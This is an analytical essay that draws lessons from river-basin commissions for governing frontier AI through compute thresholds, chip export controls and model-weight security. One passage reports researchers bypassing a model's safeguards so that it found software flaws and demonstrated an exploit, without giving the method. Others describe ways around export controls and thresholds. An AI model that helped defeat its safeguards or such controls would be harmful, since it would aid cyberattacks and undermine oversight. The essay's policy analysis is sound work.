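Before 1961, some 43 state agencies, 14 interstate agencies and 19 federal agencies had powers over the waters of the Delaware basin, according to the preamble of the *Delaware River Basin Compact* (1961). Delaware, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and Congress each passed the compact as law, creating a commission of the four governors and one presidential appointee. Each member has one vote, and three votes carry a decision, so neither a single state nor the federal government can block one.

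Any project with a substantial effect on the basin's water needs the commission's approval. The commission can also set standards for treating sewage and industrial waste, and the states promise to pass whatever laws these require. Anyone who objects to a decision on a project can challenge it in court. The commission does this work with about 35 staff, according to the profile *Delaware River Basin Commission*. The EU AI Office has about four times as many.

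A federal plan for a dam at Tocks Island, on the main river, was a prime reason for creating the commission, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Delaware River Basin Commission*. But in 1975 three of the states voted against building the dam, Pennsylvania voted in favour, and the federal member abstained. The dam was never built. In 2021 the four states voted to ban high-volume fracking for gas throughout the basin, and the federal member again abstained.

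Majority rule does not apply to the decisions where members have most to lose. In 1954 the US Supreme Court divided much of the river's water among the states and New York City. The commission cannot reduce their rights under that decree unless every party to it agrees. In a drought it can change them temporarily, but only by a unanimous vote. The members must also agree unanimously on how much each of them pays.

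The compact runs for 100 years at a time, and a state that wants to end it must give notice at least 20 years before the term expires. Only Congress kept more freedom, since it can withdraw the federal government or change the terms on which it takes part. These are strong commitments, but the members already shared a constitution, a legislature and a Supreme Court that could settle their disputes. The commission is a task-specific body under a strong central government, and international bodies have no equivalent above them.

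### Who cleaned up the Rhine?

The International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR) deals with pollution, floods and wildlife, and is separate from the Rhine navigation commission. Under the *Convention on the Protection of the Rhine*, signed in 1999, it decides unanimously, although a single abstention does not block a decision. It sends its decisions to the governments as recommendations, which they carry out under their own laws. A government that cannot do so must report this by a deadline and give its reasons, but the commission cannot impose fines.

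The International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR) achieved little in its first decades. Its members signed a treaty against chemical pollution in 1976, then spent years deciding which substances to regulate. On 1 November 1986 a warehouse of the chemical company Sandoz burned down near Basel, and water from the fire hoses carried about 20 tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine. Fish died along more than 400 kilometres of the river, and Dutch waterworks downstream stopped drawing water.

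The ministers responsible for the Rhine met soon afterwards and in 1987 adopted the Rhine Action Programme, a political commitment not backed by a treaty. The governments aimed to halve discharges of priority pollutants by 1995 and to make the river fit for salmon by 2000.

Discharges of most priority pollutants from point sources, such as factory pipes and sewage works, fell by 70 to 100 per cent between 1985 and 2000, according to the ICPR's *Rhine Action Programme (1987)*. Pollution from diffuse sources, mainly farmland, fell less. SESMAD, a database of environmental case studies, suggests this was because chemical companies could hope to sell their cleaner technology abroad, while farmers faced only costs.

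The commission's contribution to the improvement is disputed. Bernauer and Moser (1996), in *Reducing pollution of the Rhine River*, examined heavy metals and concluded that international efforts had contributed "only modestly and indirectly". They traced how cooperation could have changed polluters' behaviour and allowed for other influences on pollution over the same period. They also found informal approaches more effective than formal ones. Pollution peaked in the early 1970s, before either the chemicals treaty or the action programme, which supports their conclusion about international efforts.

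A comparison with North America also gives reason to doubt that formal rules explain the Rhine's cleanup. Verweij, in *Why Is the River Rhine Cleaner than the Great Lakes*, found that industry's discharges into the Great Lakes were more toxic than those into the Rhine, although the Great Lakes had stricter laws and agreements. Verweij attributes this partly to voluntary investments by companies along the Rhine. But the two watersheds differ in many ways besides their laws, and the companies may have invested because they expected regulation or feared another accident like the Sandoz spill.

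The commission's supporters can fairly answer that the programme was itself informal, so the finding that informal approaches worked better does not count against it. The river measurably improved, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the commission, because nobody can observe the Rhine without the ICPR.

Restoring salmon was harder. The species died out in the Rhine in the 1950s, and the states began releasing young fish in 1988. An adult reached the upper river in 1990, and biologists recorded natural reproduction in 1994. But *Reintroducing Atlantic salmon in the river Rhine for decades* (van Rijssel, Breukelaar and colleagues) estimates that only 350 to 800 adults now spawn there, compared with a population of at least hundreds of thousands in the late nineteenth century. About 0.5 to 0.6 per cent of young salmon return to spawn, but a population needs about 3 per cent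 to sustain itself. The researchers could not establish why so many disappear inland, though they discuss shipping, predators and the regulated river.

Dams also keep salmon from good spawning grounds in Switzerland. Fishways around the dams on the Upper Rhine opened one at a time between 2000 and 2025, but the one at Vogelgrun is still missing, and the map in the ICPR's *Ecological continuity in the Upper Rhine* (2025) gives no date for it beyond "as soon as possible". In June 2026 France told the commission that it was still considering the matter, according to the ICPR's *Rapport du président de la CIPR à l'assemblée plénière de 2026* (2026). The other members can ask France to hurry but cannot order it to build the fishway.

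### Federal limits on the Murray-Darling

Australia began with a body like the Rhine commission and replaced it with one that could impose limits. The Murray-Darling basin covers about a seventh of the country, across four states and the Australian Capital Territory. From 1917 a joint commission managed the Murray, and from the 1980s a council of state and federal ministers managed the wider basin. The council had to decide unanimously. It still agreed on a cap on water use in 1995, but it could not easily cut what irrigators were already taking.

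During a long drought, the federal government offered A$10 billion for a national water plan and asked the states to hand over their powers. Victoria refused at first. Parliament passed the Water Act in 2007, relying partly on the federal power to carry out treaties, such as the one protecting wetlands, and in 2008 the states agreed to transfer some powers. The Act created the Murray-Darling Basin Authority. The federal government appoints its board, so the authority is a specialised agency of a territorial government. Similarly, the EU replaced an association of Europe's aviation regulators with an agency.

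The authority's Basin Plan, which the federal water minister adopted in 2012, aimed to cut water use by about a fifth, or 2,750 billion litres a year. But the states write the detailed plans for each river valley, issue most water licences and do much of the enforcement. New South Wales missed the 2019 deadline for its valley plans by several years.

In 2017 the Australian television programme *Four Corners* reported that irrigators in New South Wales had tampered with meters and pumped water they had no right to. Ken Matthews, a former head of the National Water Commission, then reviewed the state's enforcement and found it ineffectual. A state that enforces a basin-wide limit angers its own farmers, while many of the benefits go to people and wetlands downstream in South Australia. The federal government responded in 2021 by creating an inspector-general to check on both the states and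 the authority.

Central control also led to disputes. In 2019 a South Australian royal commission concluded that the authority had acted unlawfully in setting the overall limit, because it had considered economic costs that the Act required it to disregard. In 2023 Parliament extended the deadlines for recovering the remaining water. Ending the states' veto made a limit possible, but the limit still depended on state inspectors and federal politics.

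### The missing upstream state on the Mekong

Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam founded the Mekong River Commission in 1995. China, where the river rises, and Myanmar take part only as dialogue partners. China has built a chain of large dams on its stretch of the river and has no duty to consult the commission about them. China has supplied data on river levels in the flood season since 2002, and in 2020 it agreed to share data all year. Downstream governments can use the data to prepare for high or low water, but not to change how China runs its dams.

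China has little reason to join the Mekong River Commission, since membership would restrict its dams and bring it no extra water. In 2016 it helped found a separate group, Lancang-Mekong Cooperation, which includes all six countries on the river. That group also covers trade and security, so China can link water to other subjects on which its neighbours want something from it. Such links are the advantage of general-purpose cooperation, though China, as the strongest member, is best placed to use them.

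The missing member explains only some of the commission's difficulties. Its members must notify and consult one another before building on the main river, but none has a veto. When Laos proposed the Xayaburi dam in 2010, Vietnam asked for a ten-year delay and Cambodia also objected. The four governments failed to agree, Laos went ahead in 2012, and the dam was running by 2019. Much of its electricity goes to Thailand, another member.

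Many river-basin bodies leave out at least one riparian state, as 64 of the 119 in Schmeier's database do. In 17 of those 64, the only states left out hold less than 1 per cent of the basin each, such as North Korea, which has 0.01 per cent of the Amur basin. The other 47 bodies, about two in five of the total, lack a state with 1 per cent or more. Land area is an imperfect measure of a state's importance to the basin, because a small state at the head of a river can matter more than a large one near its mouth.

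### What makes river treaties work?

Rivers differ so much that several researchers have looked for patterns across many treaties. Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, studied pairs of states that had signed any of 315 river agreements between 1950 and 2002. They gave each agreement one point for each of four features: monitoring, enforcement, a procedure for settling disputes, and a role for an international organisation. They then measured whether the two states began a militarised dispute in a given year, meaning that one threatened, displayed or used force against the other.

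Disputes were rarer under agreements with more features. Tir and Stinnett report that an agreement with all four cut the probability of a dispute by 71 per cent compared with an agreement with none. That figure looks too high, because their model's coefficient of −0.173 for each feature means that four features multiply the odds of a dispute by e^(−0.692), or about 0.5, so the probability cannot fall by more than half. A second version of their model gives reductions of 37 to 56 per cent, depending on how scarce water is, so a reduction of roughly half is a safer estimate. Pairs in which one state lay upstream of the other were 91 per cent more likely to begin a dispute.

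The disputes Tir and Stinnett counted need not have concerned water, since a border clash also qualifies. They argue that a quarrel over a river can harm relations generally. This is plausible, but it makes the link to the treaty less direct. States that get on well might also sign stronger treaties, in which case the treaty would deserve less credit. Tir and Stinnett reply that earlier research found states building stronger institutions where cooperation was harder, and that their result held when they modelled the signing of treaties separately.

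Mitchell and Zawahri (2015), in *The effectiveness of treaty design in addressing water disputes*, looked only at diplomatic disagreements over rivers and considered each treaty feature separately. Information exchange and enforcement provisions did most to keep disagreements from turning military and to help negotiations succeed. States that belonged to the same basin organisation were more likely to have militarised disputes, but also more likely to reach agreement when they negotiated. Perhaps states create such organisations for rivers they already quarrel over. A scale that gives every feature one point, as Tir and Stinnett's does, would hide these differences between features.

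Mitchell and Zawahri found enforcement to be one of the two most useful treaty features, but it is also the rarest. Only 7 per cent of the treaties in Tir and Stinnett's data included it, compared with 47 per cent for monitoring. Governments are evidently more willing to agree to share data than to accept penalties.

Two other studies support the use of specific procedures. *Climate change, conflict, and cooperation* (2015) found more cooperation between states whose treaties contained more institutional mechanisms, though some mechanisms mattered more than others. *The Effectiveness of Joint Basin Institutions in Managing International Water Disputes* (Zawahri, Schmeier and McCracken, 2025) compared the Mekong commission with joint bodies on the Indus and the Euphrates-Tigris, and concluded that data exchange, advance notification and dispute procedures help at different stages of a dispute.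 All these studies measure conflict and cooperation, not whether the rivers became cleaner or fuller.

### Who decides where a basin ends?

The political scientists William Blomquist and Edella Schlager argued in *Political Pitfalls of Integrated Watershed Management* (2005) that people have to choose the boundaries of a river-basin authority, although much of the appeal of these authorities is that rivers seem to supply them. Small basins lie inside larger ones, groundwater can cross the divides between basins, and cities pipe water from one basin to another. People also have to choose how to take decisions and to whom the decision makers will answer. Hydrology cannot settle these choices, each of which favours some groups over others.

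New York City lies outside the Delaware basin but takes about half its water from there. The city has no seat on the commission, but as a party to the 1954 decree it can block changes to its share. A commission limited to those who live in the basin would have left out the largest user of the basin's water. The fracking ban covers the Delaware basin, but Pennsylvania allows fracking in the neighbouring Susquehanna basin, so landowners in the same state on opposite sides of a ridge live under different rules.

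The members of the Rhine convention also limited its scope. It covers the river only from the outlet of Lake Constance's lower basin, and the surrounding land only where pollution there harms the Rhine or where the land matters for floods. A state could accept a body with these limits without handing over its whole water policy.

The founders of an AI body would have even less of a natural boundary to work from than the founders of a river-basin authority. If they defined frontier AI by the size of a training run, they would miss a small model with one dangerous skill, and if they defined it by ability, companies and governments would argue over the tests. Either definition would determine which companies fall under the rules and which states expect a seat on the body.

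### Three tests for an AI body

**Is the upstream party a member?** For frontier AI, the upstream states are those where companies train the most capable models, above all the United States and China. A body without them, like several current initiatives, could still share warnings, as the Mekong commission shares data on river levels, but it could not limit AI development in those states. Unlike Cambodia and Vietnam, which cannot refuse the river, states downstream of AI developers can refuse to let a company sell its model, as the EU may do. They lose that advantage when a developer publishes the model's weights.

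The Delaware commission can bind its members because domestic courts enforce its decisions. Its members accepted majority voting once they had secured a veto over their existing water rights. An AI body could similarly decide technical standards by majority vote and require unanimity on matters such as access to military systems. It would also need inspectors who are independent of the government whose companies they inspect. New South Wales had binding limits but failed to enforce them on its own irrigators, and a government that hosts a leading AI developer would have at least as much reason to be lenient.

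Dutch and German scientists sample the Rhine near the border, so the Netherlands does not have to rely on its neighbours' reports of what flows in. The closest equivalent for AI is the evaluation of released models, but nobody outside a laboratory can test a model that the developer uses only internally. A long record of progress is also hard to keep for AI, because developers' models outgrow a safety test within a year or two, whereas cadmium readings from 1985 and 2000 measure the same substance.

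An authority's apparent success also depends on what is measured. On the Rhine, discharges of the listed chemicals fell much as planned, but the salmon, which depend on the whole river, did not recover. Developers could likewise pass every test on an agreed list while serious incidents became more common. An AI body would need to track both test results and incidents, and to expect disagreement, as on the Rhine, about how much of any improvement it had caused.

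## Which design suits control of computing power?

Frontier AI has no natural geographic boundary, but the computers it depends on occupy land and draw power, which makes computing power its most territorial part. A government can inspect a data centre on its own soil without asking another state, whereas it may never learn that somebody has copied a model. But only a few countries can supply the chips, so most governments depend on foreign suppliers, and their own companies can rent computing power abroad.

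### What a training run needs

Developers measure a training run in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second in practice. That is about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. A single chip would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds to finish the run. Finishing in a hundred days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, would take about 29,000 chips.

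At 700 watts each, those chips draw about 20 megawatts before cooling. Many ordinary data centres use as much, so power consumption alone would not reveal such a run. The largest runs are harder to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations might be possible by 2030. On the assumptions above, it would occupy 58 million chips for 100 days. Belfield expected it to need 5 gigawatts, about the output of the largest nuclear power stations. That figure assumes chips far more efficient than the H100.

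A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that export nuclear technology, tries to control. The Dutch, Taiwanese and American governments could each hold up the supply of the best chips.

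### Thresholds in law

Regulators use compute as a proxy for danger because they often cannot tell what a model can do until the developer has trained it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and adds duties for its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the example above, reaching that total takes 2,900 chips running for 100 days. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A federal reporting rule used the same figure until President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

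Both laws add up all the compute used to develop a model, wherever the developer used it. Splitting a run between two countries therefore leaves the developer's duty unchanged but makes a breach harder to detect. Suppose a company performs 6 × 10²⁵ operations in one country, copies the half-trained model to another and performs 6 × 10²⁵ more there. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but officials who can inspect only the data centres in their own country see a run well below 10²⁶. They need figures from both countries to check the total.

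Developers can also reach a given ability with less training. Ansari describes four ways, identified by other researchers, to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute to run the model. The last needs no extra training. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ by making many attempts at each problem or reasoning for longer. Neither the European threshold nor the old federal one counts the compute used to run a model.

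Training methods improve as well. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and the number of chips needed will fall from 29,000 to 2,900. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that experts revise the limits regularly, and also when a model reaches a given performance with less compute than before. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament.

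Belfield expects thresholds to rise over time so that they catch only the few largest training runs. A rising threshold tracks the frontier and keeps the number of regulated companies at perhaps five to ten, most of them in two countries, so a small group of states could administer it. A falling threshold tracks a particular dangerous capability, such as designing weapons, and brings more companies and countries under the rules each year. It would eventually need nearly every state with a data centre to take part.

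### American chip controls in 2026

Export rules act earlier, by controlling who may have the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and its foreign direct product rule lets it extend those restrictions to chips made abroad with American technology. The policy has changed course four times in two years.

- **January 2025.** BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.
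- **May 2025.** The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.
- **January 2026.** The government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to buyers in China, and began to judge applications case by case. The rule, in the Federal Register (2026), limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the quantity sold for use in the United States. An American laboratory must test samples first, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
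- **November 2026.** BIS tightened the rules on data centres outside China that serve Chinese companies.

The January rule sets a generous limit. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, enough for 17 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

The November rule closed an old gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS held in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore lawfully use the same chip in Malaysia. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to prevent this kind of circumvention through third countries.

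Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 H100 or H200 chips reach that threshold. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the commerce secretary considers more likely than most countries to pass chips on, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

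The threshold covers a single data centre or several linked ones, meaning sites on a network that share work as one system. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of 39 unlinked data centres and have enough chips for the 10²⁶ run. But to train a single model across all of them, it would have to connect them, which would probably make them count as linked. It could run a finished model without connecting them, because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own share of requests. The rule is therefore better at stopping large training runs than at limiting how widely a company can use the models it already has.

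### Finding the chips and the customers

Criminal cases suggest that smuggling is large enough to matter. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over at least $2.5 billion of AI servers (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026). The accused allegedly showed an American inspector fake equipment. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,000 chips, more than twice the number in the worked example. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced another case in October.

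Other cases depend on authorities in Asia. Taiwan indicted nine people in August for allegedly forging documents to hide exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The US Justice Department is also investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, over suspected breaches of the export rules. American officials say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *USA bekräftar brottsutredning mot Megaspeed* (2026). Prosecutors have yet to prove many of these accusations, and the cases don't show what share of all chips is smuggled because they include only the schemes investigators found.

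Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. The options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. For example, a server in a known place can time a chip's reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a poor connection also causes delay, but if a chip never replies, the exporter at least knows where to start looking.

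The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. It does sell a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026).

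The inspections may be the weaker part. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the bill provides for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require any check. The fake equipment in the Super Micro case supports the concern that owners could prepare for audits.

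Inspectors need to check far fewer chips if they choose them at random and arrive unannounced. If an operator has secretly sold 1 per cent of its 100,000 chips, an inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This does not hold if the operator learns the serial numbers in advance or can borrow chips for the day.

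Cloud companies' customer checks follow the same principle as banks' checks against money laundering. They suit training, because a customer who wants thousands of chips for months is conspicuous and signs a contract. Ansari points out that they suit running models less well, because a provider then handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software. The US government has so far required these checks mainly as a condition of selling chips. A data centre operator in Singapore that wants the next generation of chips must know who owns its customers, even though no international agreement requires it.

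### Three homes for the task

Supplier states could keep acting alone, as the United States mostly does, or form a club with common rules. A wider group of states could instead create an international registry of who holds each chip, and an inspectorate to check the entries. Each option offers different ways to deal with the leaks.

| Way round the controls | Supplier state alone | Club of supplier states | Registry with inspectors |
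|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Prosecutes its own exporters, but needs help abroad | Members compare sales records and prosecute in several countries | Random counts reveal missing chips |
| Data centres and rented chips abroad | Threatens to cut off future sales | Makes the same threat, with no rival supplier for the buyer to turn to | Host countries report large customers |
| A run split between countries | Sees the part on its own territory | Sees the parts in member countries | Adds up the parts, if both countries report honestly |
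| More efficient training | Can only tighten its limits | Can only tighten its limits | Can only tighten its limits, which requires more members |

A government acting alone can move quickly, and it has police and courts to enforce its rules. The November rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote for BIS to issue, took effect three days after BIS filed it, with no prior public comment. But the five countries that BIS singled out had no vote on the rule, and companies building data centres, which takes years, must plan around a policy that may change again within months. Export controls also do not restrain American developers, so they do not protect a foreign hospital worried about a model trained in the United States.

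A club would bring in the other governments that control chokepoints. Its members would be the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, which makes essential equipment and materials, and South Korea, which makes much of the memory. Five members form only 10 pairs, so Scharpf's law is little obstacle. But controlling supply is a weakest-link good, and every member's companies would gain by selling what the others refuse to sell. The club would therefore have to spread the lost sales among its members as well as set common rules.

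A body controlling computing power would also have to include Taiwan, which most states do not recognise and which belongs to neither the United Nations nor ICAO. A task-specific body can handle this more easily than a general-purpose one. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a separate customs territory, without settling whether it is a state.

Belfield goes further and proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The plan starts with a unique identity number for every chip and a registry, then adds a record of each change of owner, random audits, and eventually security features on the chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would respond late, and the auditor would learn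 nothing else about its work.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, also want a global registry, along with caps on chip production and hardware that blocks training beyond a set limit. They want governments to be able to halt the largest training runs. A registry that only counts chips requires much less of its members, and governments that disagree about a halt could still find it useful.

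The registry is the only one of the three that could cover the supplier states' own laboratories, which also makes it the hardest to set up. Belfield would use access to chips to persuade states to join, and this would probably work on Brazil or Indonesia. It would offer little to the United States, which already has the chips and would have to admit foreign inspectors to its most valuable companies. A club could start sooner, enforce its rules through its members' courts, and let buyers join a registry in return for a more dependable supply. American developers would then remain outside the inspections until the United States wanted the same access to other countries' data centres.

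### Will those outside build their own chips?

Any control on chips gives the countries it excludes a reason to make their own. China is building a domestic industry, and Huawei already sells AI chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes with older lithography machines. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy these chips, which pays for the development of the next generation.

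Defenders of the controls can reply that China wanted this industry anyway, and that it will need years to reproduce every chokepoint technology before it can match its rivals. Both arguments are plausible, and nobody can know what China would have done without the controls. Supporters of sales to China hope that chips a generation behind the best will keep its developers dependent on American suppliers, but after four changes of policy, Chinese developers would be rash to rely on those suppliers.

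The objection is strongest against a state acting alone, because such a state offers the excluded countries nothing in return. An agreement that exchanges chips for inspection gives most buyers a cheaper option than building their own chip industry. It would do less to dissuade China from building one, because China worries that another government could cut off its supply.

Even if China succeeds in making advanced chips, compute could still be governed, because there would probably be fewer makers than there are for many nuclear goods. But a club without China would then resemble the Mekong commission, which China, the upstream state, has not joined. China would have more reason to join the club than the commission, since it would be a supplier with its own chips to count and customers to check.

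## Which design suits control of model weights?

Model weights are harder than chips to keep inside a border because they are a computer file. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and takes about 37 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner of a secret model may not notice a theft.

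Using the copy costs more than making it, because a model of this size needs at least 35 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to load. That is still far too few to trigger chip controls. A data centre just under the American threshold of about 760 chips could hold 21 copies.

### Theft, release and remote access

A model can reach another country in three ways, and governments have very different powers over each.

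| Route | Who decides | What the foreign user gets | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The thief | A private copy | Only by finding every copy |
| Deliberate release | The developer | A copy to run and modify | No |
| Remote access | The developer, request by request | Answers, while the weights stay put | Yes, by closing the account |

The release and theft of model weights can be hard to tell apart. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, and Meta sent takedown requests but could not retrieve the copies.

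Remote access leaves the developer in control of the weights, but a rival can still train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, and the developer can watch for accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests.

### Who has to guard the weights?

Security against theft is a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends mostly on the least secure holder. Suppose five organisations hold the same model, or models of similar ability. Four each face a 1 per cent risk of theft a year, and the fifth faces a 20 per cent risk. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.8), or about 23 per cent. If the first four halve their risk, the combined risk falls to about 22 per cent. If instead the fifth cuts its risk to 5 per cent, the combined risk falls to about 9 per cent.

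Protecting model weights requires cooperation only from the countries where someone holds a valuable copy, whereas eradicating smallpox required every country's. There are few such countries for now, and developers control how many there are, because every data centre that answers requests needs the weights on its own chips. If a company serves foreign customers from data centres at home, their governments need not take part. If it opens a data centre abroad to give those customers faster answers, the host country's police, courts and intelligence services also affect the security of the weights.

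The countries that most need to take part are also the most likely to steal model weights. American officials worry above all about Chinese intelligence services, and Chinese developers have the same reason to fear American ones. An inspector who learns how a laboratory protects its weights also learns how to steal them, so neither government would let joint inspectors in. The two governments could still agree on a written security standard and each inspect the laboratories in its own country.

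Home governments have more reason to inspect the security of model weights strictly than New South Wales had to inspect water use on the Murray-Darling. If lax inspection lets a foreign rival steal a model from a country's leading company, that country's government suffers directly. It has less reason to worry about theft by criminals who would use the model to attack hospitals in other countries.

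### Two American attempts

BIS's diffusion framework of January 2025 covered chips and would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 allies. It left out open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. The licence requirement never applied in practice, because BIS dropped the framework two days before companies had to comply.

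The second attempt stopped remote access instead. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cyber-defence partners. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The department did not publish its order, so the main record is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It describes a ban on access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter ordering the ban gave no details of the security concern.

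Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The technique led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. It also reports that Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

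In Anthropic's tests, every model could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding. But if it is right, foreigners could get elsewhere whatever the order denied them.

The order's legal basis does not fit remote access well. European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) traces it to the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving a foreigner controlled technology in the United States as an export. The order therefore barred a French engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office but not an American living in Paris. BIS had held for years that renting out computing power was not an export, yet this order stopped foreigners from sending questions to a computer in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies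 to consider whether they need nationality controls on their users.

The episode shows how fast one territorial government can act when the weights stay on servers it can reach. It also shows that users bear the consequences. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 companies, complained that hospitals, banks and public authorities could lose a service without warning or appeal. It wants Europe to triple public investment in its own models. Washington also made a request of OpenAI, which at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

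### China's draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The full draft, which also covers biomedicine and solar power, would ban 14 technologies and restrict 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban the export of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a licence for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Some controls depend on training data, such as a ban on exporting large models trained on what the state classes as "core data", as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported.

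A ministry spokesperson explained how the rules would treat companies that take restricted models abroad, in answers that CCTV News published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Installs the model on servers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
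| Installs it in the company's own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Publishes the technology as open source | An export, with an automatic licence |

Under the Chinese Ministry of Commerce notice *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the draft excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

China's controls apply only when the technology itself is transferred, so they would not restrict the kind of access that Washington cut off in June. This suits a government that wants its companies to sell abroad without handing over their best work. It also leaves open release, the largest route for transferring weights, almost unrestricted. The exception would be a model that falls under the ban, since no licence is available for prohibited technology. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can write good malware.

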